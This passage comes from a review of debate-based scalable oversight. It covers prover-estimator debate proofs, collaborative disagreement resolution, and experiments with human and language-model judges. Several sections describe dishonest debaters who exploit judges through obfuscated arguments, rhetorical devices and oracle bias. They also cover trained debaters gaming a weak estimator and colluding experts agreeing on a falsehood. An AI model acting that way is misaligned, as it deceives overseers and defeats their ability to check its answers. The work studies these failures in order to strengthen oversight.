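| Two | 99% | gains 0.01 (99 times in 100) | loses 0.99 (once in 100) | 0 |

If Alice bet "too high" instead, her gains and losses would swap, and she would still average zero. She also makes nothing from the earlier bets, because Bob's probabilities are consistent. They imply that one of the ten subclaims is false, which matches the probability of zero he gave the original claim. In the older protocol, he would have lost 99 debates out of 100 because of the same ignorance.

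Bob can find these probabilities easily because the problem is symmetrical. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist and that Bob can compute them with limited computation. Their construction first treats every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. It then searches for a way of querying Alice that distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth, adjusts the probabilities to weaken that test, and repeats. The number of corrections needed is at most proportional to 2^q/δ², so the resulting Bob is not enormously larger than Alice.

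Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. It shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way. An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test, which is a problem for someone testing an expert. In this protocol, though, it lets an honest debater defend itself against an argument whose flaw it can't find.

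The proof also requires that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. In the comments on the post announcing the protocol, a reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, perhaps with Bob able to read Alice's reasoning, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger.

### What the theorems guarantee

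Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result for each side. Write d for the number of times Alice splits a claim.

The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. She must know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, and her argument must be stable, a condition explained below. She bets in the direction of the truth each time and picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest off. If Bob's opening probability is wrong by e, he saves at most e/ρ^(d+1) on the opening payment but loses at least e/ρ^d later, which is ρ times as much.

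The second, soundness, is that for any strategy Alice might adopt there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average earnings to

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as the designer likes, at the cost of a larger Bob. This needs no assumption about the stability of her arguments. Suppose ρ is 4 and there are six splits. An honest Alice with stable arguments earns at least 1/16,384 per question, and an Alice who is right half the time earns at most about half that. These payments are tiny, but rewards in training matter relative to one another.

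Together they give the equilibrium theorem. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds as well as possible. Alice must commit first, because the construction of Bob uses a fixed copy of her. If stable arguments exist and Alice can answer the subclaims on nearly all questions, then in every such equilibrium, including approximate ones, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. Each condition can fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy in the example above, each could fail on no more than one question in about 1.6 million.

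Bob's size is also a concern, because the upper bound on it grows in proportion to 2 to the power 3q and to 1/η². With ten subclaims per split (q = 10), the first factor is already about a billion, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep q small. Bob may need to be much smaller than the bound, and in the prime example he only had to divide by ten, but it is unclear whether a real estimator could keep up with a real prover.

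If training finds a good Bob, Alice's average earnings show, without an answer key, whether the debates are working. Earnings close to 1/ρ^(d+1) mean she is usually right, and lower earnings mean she is lying or can't find stable arguments. But a weak Bob would also let a dishonest Alice earn a lot, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the protocol on questions about long reading passages. They used a small language model with about a billion parameters in both roles and larger models as the oracle. They reported that the training didn't work and that the debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The experiment was a limited test of the theory because the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and because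 Guan and Hou trained it on its Brier score for subclaims the oracle had labelled instead of on the money it lost to the prover.

### Which true arguments the protocol gives up

The stability condition limits how much small errors about subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose someone corrupts the true answers to the subclaims, possibly in a coordinated way, so that each one is wrong with probability at most ε. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such corruption, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

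Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug find that it works. Suppose 400 out of 600 do. If 100 of those 400 were flawed and really pointed the other way, the studies would be evenly split and there would be no majority. Picking the 100 at random makes each favourable study wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion wrong with probability 1. The conclusion's error probability is then 4 times that of each favourable study, and no other way of choosing the flawed studies gives a higher ratio, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. With a bare majority of 301 studies, ρ would be 301.

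A claim that requires all of its ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because making one of them false at random corrupts each with probability 1/10 and always overturns the conclusion. Suppose that the number in the debate really is prime, that Alice honestly says none of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that the designer has set ρ to 4. A dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities as before, saying that the number is not prime and that each subclaim is 90 per cent likely, and stay consistent through every later split. After six splits, his probability for the final claim is off by one part in a million. Alice therefore earns one millionth instead of the 1/16,384 she would have earned against an honest Bob, which is nearly as little as she would earn for an obfuscated argument.

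Setting ρ to 10 would accommodate such arguments, but it would reduce an honest Alice's guaranteed earnings to one part in ten million. A useful training signal would then take on the order of a million debates to appear, about as many as there are final claims to check, compared with about 4,000 debates when ρ is 4. The protocol therefore saves effort only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. This may be hard to arrange, as the drug example shows. A single step with 600 subclaims would make the bound on Bob's size astronomically large, so Alice would have to split the survey into steps with only a few subclaims each, and every step would have to be stable.

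An earlier version of the theorem was wrong on this point. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) described a protocol in which Bob stated the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, and its definition of stability limited errors in those conditional probabilities. In the prime example, Bob's probability for each subclaim taken alone is off by only 10 points. But given that the first nine are true, he is certain that the tenth is false, which is off by 100 points, so a limit on conditional errors doesn't cover this lie. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, and the July 2026 version instead limits the errors in each subclaim's overall probability.

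Barnes welcomed the original result but said it shouldn't greatly change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the difficulty as telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and anyone can avoid being deceived if they reject both. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, a debate researcher, thought the result should significantly change most people's views, since it shows that obfuscation threatens only the usefulness of debate, not its safety.

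How much is lost depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, because one wrong step can ruin them, but debaters could write them in a formal language for a computer to check. Conclusions from many noisy observations are more likely to have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give the example of a code reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it. The programmer can respond with enough tests that the code probably works even if the reviewer distrusts any one of them. Barnes thought that some honest debaters in her experiments might have won if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

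Stating probabilities does not correct the oracle, which still has to track the truth on the final claims. It may also give Alice a new way to exploit the oracle's mistakes. In the comments on the 2025 post, Charlie Steiner asked what Bob should do about a systematic human bias. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime but would also agree that 7 times 13 is 91. If Bob gives "91 is prime" a high probability to match the judge, Alice can split the claim into possible factors and show that his probabilities are inconsistent. If he gives it a low probability, she can let the judge, who believes it, rule on it. Irving accepted that systematic bias could undermine the protocol, and was particularly worried about using the protocol for safety research, where people badly want new ideas to work.

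### Experts who try to agree

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate allows for Alice lying throughout. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead rely on AI experts that try to find the truth and have reasonably well-calibrated confidence.

Two experts begin with different answers, one of which is right. On each turn, each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each expert then revises its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The exchange ends when the experts agree or after a fixed number of turns. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and gives a verdict.

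Jiang and colleagues' main theorem is that the judge will be at least as accurate in their protocol as in a debate if the judge is weak enough and the experts are reasonably calibrated. A very weak judge can only guess between two debaters who never concede, so it is right about half the time. If the experts settle on the right answer themselves, the judge only has to accept it. In the proof, Jiang and colleagues give each expert a calibration score β, argue that an expert ends up wrong with probability at most 4β, and conclude that both end up right with probability at least 1 − 8β.

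This argument has a gap. The score compares the expert's confidence in the correct answer with whether the expert *chose* that answer, so an expert that is always certain of the wrong answer and always chooses it gets a perfect score of 0. The bound does hold if β is an ordinary Brier score, which compares the expert's confidence with the truth. But a low Brier score requires accuracy as well as calibration. Judge C is perfectly calibrated, yet its score of 0.21 would make 1 − 8β negative. The bound beats a coin toss only if β is below 1/16, so the theorem in effect assumes that the experts usually know the answer.

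The experiments used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which a pair of expert models had disagreed. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much smaller models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
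| Stronger expert in each pair, alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of judge, experts and question set, but on average the judge would have done slightly better by always siding with the stronger expert. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which each expert was right about half the time at the start, so that always siding with one of them would have scored about 50 per cent. In this version, disagreement resolution beat debate in eleven of twelve combinations. It scored between 66 and 77 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the exchange helped the experts find the right answer there. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it scored only 34 to 52 per cent.

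The evidence that calibration caused the improvement is weaker. Jiang and colleagues report scores of around 0.1 for turns on which an expert ended with the right answer and around 0.5 when it ended with the wrong one, and suggest that better calibration leads to agreement on the truth. They converted the experts' stated confidence of high, medium or low into 75, 50 or 25 per cent. An expert that always said "high" would therefore score 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong, close to what they measured. Calibration can be judged only by looking at right and wrong answers together. On this scale, β also cannot fall below 1/16, so the theorem could not have guaranteed better than even odds in these experiments.

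The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The experts agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. It therefore behaved almost exactly like judge C. With stronger judges the advantage reversed, and debate led by about three points. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. If both experts deliberately agreed on a falsehood, a judge that accepts nearly every consensus would approve it.

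## Experiments with human judges

The guarantees of debate assume a judge who rules correctly, but only experiments can show how often people do. Experimenters give judges questions whose answers the experimenters already know, then compare the judges' verdicts and stated confidence with those answers. In the first successful experiments, from 2023 and 2024, judges were accurate and fairly well calibrated. Results have been less encouraging when judges held opinions of their own or debaters used rhetorical tricks.

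### Judges who had not read the story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues tried longer debates on questions from the same collection, QuALITY. They left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle, so a debater could not win with a single quotation. Most readers who had 45 seconds with the story got the questions they used wrong, while all those with unlimited time got them right.

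Michael and colleagues had nineteen people serve as both debaters and judges. The judges were correct in 84 per cent of debates between people and 74 per cent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

The judges also had good reasons to state honest credences. A judge's score was the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they had asked for. This is a proper scoring rule, so judges who overstated their confidence would have lowered their average score. The screen showed judges what they would score if either answer was correct, and they learned the correct answer after every debate.

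Under these conditions, the final ECE in human debates was 0.11, an average gap of 11 percentage points between the judges' credence and how often they were right. Since the judges had started near 50 per cent, this fairly good calibration implies that their confident verdicts were right more often than their hesitant ones. However, they were overconfident in their most confident verdicts, which an overseer is most likely to accept without a second check.

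Many of the judges' mistakes in debates had causes that practice could remove. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46 per cent, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. But in consultancies between people, 52 per cent of the mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would be better at obscuring it.

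Khan and colleagues used questions from the same collection but had language models argue. After a test phase, they kept 21 of their 30 judges, choosing them by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. This avoided using the correct answers to pick the judges, though it would also favour people who shared the same mistakes.

| What the judge had | People right | Model judges right |
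|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% (estimate) | 93% |

People scored 88 per cent with a debate, nearly as high as the score estimated for readers of the whole story. They also scored 60 per cent without any help, presumably because the wording of some questions gave the answer away, so the debaters don't account for all of the 88 per cent.

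Khan and colleagues measured calibration with Brier scores and found it better in debates than in consultancies. Their judges tended to be underconfident, whereas the New York judges were overconfident at the highest confidence levels. Underconfidence is the safer error for an overseer because it leads to unnecessary checks rather than unjustified trust. Confidence also helped in choosing which verdicts to keep, and debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy at every confidence threshold Khan and colleagues set.

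### What more persuasive debaters did to accuracy

Khan and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters of varying skill, some by having a language model write several arguments and keeping the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The debaters then played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and each received an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. Two ratings that differ by d points predict that the stronger player wins with probability

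1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Each debater got separate ratings for arguing for the correct answer and the incorrect one. When two copies of the same debater face each other, the gap between these ratings gives the judge's expected accuracy. With no gap, the judge is right half the time, and with a gap of 200 points, 76 per cent of the time. The gap was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall, so judges were more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued. Selecting more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy, because it helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

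The debate result is attractive because a developer can measure persuasiveness without knowing the correct answers. Optimising for wins would be safe if more persuasive debaters always made judges more accurate. But Khan and colleagues' strongest selection method was to pick the best of a small number of drafts, up to sixteen in their main comparison, and training selects far more strongly than that.

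### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people and models as judges of claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people already have beliefs, unlike a science fiction story they haven't read. It separated judges with mainstream beliefs from sceptical ones. Debate again did better than consultancy. The most accurate judges were language models playing human characters, which outperformed both the people and the models without an assigned character.

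In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from earlier experiments in which simple protocols had appeared to help people oversee AI systems. They concluded that the people had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. In one of their own experiments, people who researched a question online became more confident in an AI system's answer even when the answer was wrong.

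Carro and colleagues studied judges' prior beliefs by asking about them before each debate or consultancy. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 subtopics of ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. Judges first said what they believed about the subject in general, for example whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a strong language model. The judges were members of the public with no expertise in the subjects, and each took part in only one session. The analysis covered 507 people across five experiments.

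Asking judges for an answer both before and after the protocol shows how often they correct a wrong answer and how often they abandon a right one. Final accuracy alone can't show this, and a protocol that caused both changes equally often would leave accuracy unchanged.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 (41%) | 41 (51%) |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
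| Abandoned a right answer | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Right at the end | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |

In consultancy, judges changed their minds about equally often whether they had started out right or wrong, so a change of mind was not evidence that their first answer had been wrong. Of the 23 judges who changed their minds after a debate, 19 ended up right, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if they had switched at random. The 69 who kept their answer were right 49 per cent of the time, so nearly all the information in the final verdicts came from the judges who switched.

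The rise from 41 to 58 per cent was statistically significant, but accuracy started unusually low. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The pattern of changes is stronger evidence that debate helped. The final accuracy of 58 per cent was far below the 84 and 88 per cent of the earlier studies. Those judges were trained or practised and could rely on quotations verified by the experimenters' software, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges had to rely on the debaters' own claims.

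Debate did not fully overcome wrong beliefs. Accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent among judges who began with a false general belief, still below chance, and from 62 to 70 per cent among those who began with a true one.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of the debate transferred, by asking 89 other people about a different subtopic afterwards. These participants were right 58 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit did transfer, but the evidence is weak because the 95 per cent interval, 49 to 67 per cent, includes chance.

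The judges' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 58 to 68 after a debate. It rose more, from 57 to 73, after a consultancy with a single adviser, even though their accuracy fell slightly.

### Groups of people

Since single judges were often wrong, Carro and colleagues also took the majority verdict of 72 groups, each made up of three people who had separately judged the same debate. The groups were right 43 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised the final figure to 65 per cent, the best result for human judges in the study. That is only two more correct groups out of 72, however, and weighting also added two correct groups before anyone had read a debate.

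Voting improved accuracy by about as much as would be expected if the judges' errors were independent. In the experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right 59 per cent of the time after the debate. The majority vote of three such judges would be right 63 per cent of the time if their errors were independent.

Their errors were related to their beliefs, though. Groups reached 83 per cent after the debate when most members began with a true general belief, but only 42 per cent when most began with a false one.

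Discussion also made judges more confident without clearly making them more accurate. In one experiment, people who had judged the same debate talked it over for three to ten minutes in an online chat. Their accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 per cent. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposing statements. Accuracy rose by about three points, which is well within chance, and confidence rose by five. In neither experiment was the rise in confidence good evidence that discussion had improved the verdicts.

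### Language models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models that they considered weaker than the debater. The results are more mixed than the title of their paper, which says that weaker models do not correct their judgements through debate.

Without any instruction about what to believe, the models answered most questions correctly before reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent after it read them, a drop just short of statistical significance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85 to 90. Three other proprietary models changed little. Accuracy fell in all three small open models, most of all in Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent. These figures don't allow a fair comparison between models and people, because a model that starts at 85 per cent has much less to gain from a debate than people who start at 41.

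To make the comparison closer, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Instructed belief and protocol | Right before | Right after | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, debate | 91% | 93% | 82 |
| False, debate | 13% | 8% | 80 |
| True, consultancy | 92% | 75% | 80 |
| False, consultancy | 11% | 21% | 77 |

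The human judges with false beliefs moved a long way towards the truth after a debate, but this model moved slightly further from it. Consultancy moved both groups' accuracy towards chance, which is what would happen if the model tended to side with whoever was advising it. The confidence figures are the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use them, because they were almost the same for a group that was right 93 per cent of the time as for one that was right 8 per cent of the time. Nobody could have told from them that an instruction had ruined the judge's accuracy.

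Other models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4 to 20 per cent, and GPT-4o improved significantly when Carro and colleagues combined its results for both beliefs. It is also unclear how far the experiment measured belief, because the instructions asked each model to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving wrong answers may simply have been following these instructions.

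Panels of seven models judged no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their group accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Even when they did not have to agree, copies in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. Discussion improved accuracy, from 58 to 64 per cent, only in panels of seven that varied both the models and the characters assigned to them. Since Carro and colleagues varied the two together, either could be responsible for the improvement.

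### When one debater changes its rhetoric

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone can win a debate. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, only one of whom was guilty. The debaters had the whole story, but the 369 human judges saw only the arguments. Each judge read one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: it kept returning to its opening facts, committed logical fallacies, used needless jargon or argued at greater length. This side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect.

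The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The largest estimate was for length, which was not purely a matter of style because the longer version included an additional reason with supporting facts. A judge who gave weight to another relevant reason was not necessarily making a mistake.

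The figure of 8.6 points is an average across the two speakers. Judges chose the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when that speaker used a device, and 50 per cent when the second speaker did. Half of that difference is 8.6 points. But when neither speaker used a device, judges chose the first speaker 71 per cent of the time. Devices therefore seem to have helped the second speaker a great deal and the first not at all. Only 72 people judged debates without devices, so this pattern may be due to chance, but it still makes the size of the effect less certain than it would appear from the average alone.

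Overall accuracy hardly changed, because truthful and untruthful debaters used the devices equally often. About 52 per cent of verdicts were right when one side used a device, and about 51 per cent when neither did. Judges therefore did barely better than a coin toss even in ordinary debates, which is a serious problem for debate in itself. If only the untruthful debaters had used the devices, accuracy would have been roughly nine points lower.

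Judges were poor at noticing the devices. Among those whose debate contained one, 55 per cent said they had noticed biased argument, compared with 49 per cent of those whose debate contained none. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other judges. They were no more accurate, though, because discounting a debater for its style is a mistake when the debater is right. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with detective stories reliably helped.

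Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the truthful side spoke first in two of them. The difference could equally have arisen because those two stories were easier to judge. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, 72 and 66 per cent were right on the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51 and 29 per cent on the two where it spoke second.

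### Whether high confidence means a reliable verdict

The two studies from October 2026 support different conclusions about how an overseer should interpret a judge's high confidence. Carro and colleagues pooled roughly 220 verdicts that people had given after a debate, of which 61 per cent were right. Accuracy was 74 per cent among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75 per cent among those with a confidence of at least 85. The latter group contained 28 per cent of all the verdicts, or about 60.

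In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 107 judges, or 29 per cent, rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Fewer than half of them were right, and accuracy varied little with confidence. More confident judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to side with the debater who had used a device.

Both results cover about the most confident 30 per cent of judges, so the different scales do not explain why the results conflict. Sample size does not explain it either, at least on a simple calculation, because the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. The interval for 45 right verdicts out of 60 is about 63 to 84 per cent. The interval for 53 out of 107, the most that could have been right in the other study, is about 40 to 59 per cent.

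However, this calculation treats each verdict as independent evidence, but many verdicts concern the same question. Carro and colleagues used 100 subtopics, and Liu and colleagues used four stories. A story that misleads one reader is likely to mislead many, so more judges of the same four stories would not show whether confidence is reliable on other stories.

The choice of questions could produce both results even if people's confidence works the same way everywhere. Suppose people are more confident when they give the answer that most others would find convincing. In "Our Quarterback Is Missing", 72 per cent of those who explained their verdicts were right, so the confident judges would mostly have been right too. In "The Missing Briefcase", only 29 per cent were right, so the confident judges would mostly have been wrong. Pooling the stories would then make confidence look useless as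 a sign of accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the more popular answer was usually correct, so the same habit would make confidence look like a good sign of accuracy.

This explanation is untested, but it fits the way Liu and colleagues chose their wrong answers. For each story, they used the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had most often thought guilty. Carro and colleagues also tried to write plausible false statements, but their judges could sometimes draw on general knowledge. For example, a judge who remembers Concorde would be hard to convince that supersonic airliners never flew, and would have good reason to be confident. A judge who hasn't read the detective story being debated has only the debaters to rely on.

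General knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues' judges also knew nothing about their stories and still gave useful confidence ratings. However, they had verified quotations, and they were trained judges selected by the experimenters. The judges in both newer studies were members of the public who judged one real debate each. Their lack of practice might explain why both groups were less accurate than the judges in the early studies, but not why the two groups differed from each other.

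Another possible cause is how Liu and colleagues selected their debates. They kept a debate with a device only if the device moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using it and moved none the other way. The 8.6-point shift therefore probably overstates what the same devices would do in unselected debates. Persuasive but uninformative text could also make people confident for bad reasons. But half of these debates favoured the truth, and the debates without devices were not screened and produced equally poor accuracy. Selection seems more likely to have enlarged the shift than to have made confident judges unreliable.

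Even in the more favourable study, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right only 75 per cent of the time, so their ratings were too high to be read as probabilities. The ratings still helped to identify the more reliable verdicts, since only about 56 per cent of the less confident ones were right.

An overseer who kept only the judges' most confident verdicts would have raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent in Carro and colleagues' debates, but would not have improved it in Liu and colleagues'. The overseer could not have told from the judges' confidence whether discarding the less confident verdicts would improve accuracy.

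## Experiments with language models as judges

Language models are much cheaper judges than people, so experimenters can test them on far more questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million model calls to cover nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro). These models are now old, so the differences between protocols are more interesting than the scores.

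### Weak judges and stronger debaters

In three of the tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. The ninth task used questions about images, which the judge could also see.

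Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did when the experimenters assigned the consultant its answer. Kenton and colleagues admitted that this was an easy comparison for debate to win, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering, in which the judge picks an answer without help, is harder for debate to beat, and comparing the two tests whether the debaters improve the judge's accuracy at all.

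When the judge could not see the article, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, but judges did better still when they could read the article. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did better alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. Only one of the four judges improved, and only modestly, so these results are weak evidence that debate helps when the debaters have no private information.

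Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other twelve came from a set of questions designed to test for common misconceptions. Half of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer, so some of the verdicts may not have been mistakes.

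Few changes to the procedure mattered. Judges did no better when debates ran for three rounds instead of one, or when debaters submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters'. More persuasive debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mainly on the tasks with a hidden article, but the trend was weaker and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found.

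### When the consultant chooses its answer

A real AI system would usually argue for the answer it would choose as correct. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues looked only at the consultancies in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen. These answers were right 88 per cent of the time on the tasks with an article, 84 per cent on the five text tasks without one and 71 per cent on the image task.

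The judges agreed with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Their acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, like judge C's. In debates where one side defended its preferred answer, judges were much better at rejecting that answer when it was wrong, but they also rejected more right answers.

Accuracy can hide this difference. On the tasks with an article, judges were more accurate in consultancy than in debate. If a consultant is right on 880 of 1,000 questions, a judge that accepts 90 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers will be correct 804 times. A judge that accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 45 per cent of the wrong ones will be correct only 770 times. The first judge scores higher because it accepts most answers from a consultant that is usually right, but only the second judge's acceptance is evidence that the consultant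 is right.

Judges also did worse against consultants who would have chosen a wrong answer themselves than against consultants who were assigned one. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions that fool a strong model are harder than average. A judge may therefore be worse at catching a strong model's own mistakes than its record of rejecting assigned wrong answers suggests.

### Later experiments

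Later work supports the finding that model judges depend too much on a single consultant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, two of the model judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, became more accurate when the consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. GPT-4o did better with stronger consultants, but weak and strong consultants swayed Qwen equally.

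The finding that debate beats consultancy on every task has held up less well. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a consultant that defended its own solution, using coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate helped in three of their five debater-judge pairings and made no difference in the other two.

They measured this with macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions is high if the judge identifies most of them and rarely calls a wrong solution correct. Macro-F1 averages that score with the F1 score for incorrect solutions. A judge that endorsed every solution when 74 per cent were correct would have a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it would score 0 on the incorrect ones. In the three successful pairings, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points and reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 points.

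Elasky and colleagues found that in all three of these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked the solution far less often once a critic had commented on it. These differences may explain the results, but with only five pairings that is still a hypothesis. If it is right, it could also explain some of the weak results on Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a hidden article, where the judge either had debaters no better than itself or ignored a flaw that one of them had found. Carro and colleagues also had mixed results with model judges, although debate helped people.

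### How to get a credence from a model

None of these comparisons shows whether an overseer can trust a model judge's confidence. Researchers obtain that confidence in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same judge.

The simplest is to ask the judge to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its verdict.

A second method uses the probabilities from which the model generates its text. Before writing "A" or "B", the model computes a score for each. If the scores are s(A) and s(B), the probability of A, ignoring any other output, is

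P(A) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)).

A logit lead of 2 for A gives a probability of 88 per cent. This method works best for judges that answer immediately. If a judge reasons at length first, the reasoning usually settles the answer before the final letter, so the probability will be near 100 per cent however doubtful the reasoning was.

A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of runs that agree with the majority as the judge's credence. If seven out of ten verdicts favour A, the credence in A is 70 per cent. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, and the method measures consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will get a credence of 100 per cent.

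The fourth method is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts whether the verdict is right from the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Researchers need access to these activations, and they fit the probe to verdicts they already know to be right or wrong.

### Accuracy and calibration on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The judge sees both answers but no debate. The table gives the results for stated confidence and for ten repeated runs, with the ECE in percentage points.

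| Judge | Right (stated confidence) | ECE | Right (majority of ten) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 79% | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 85% | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 76% | 18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66% | 27 | 68% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 64% | 35 |
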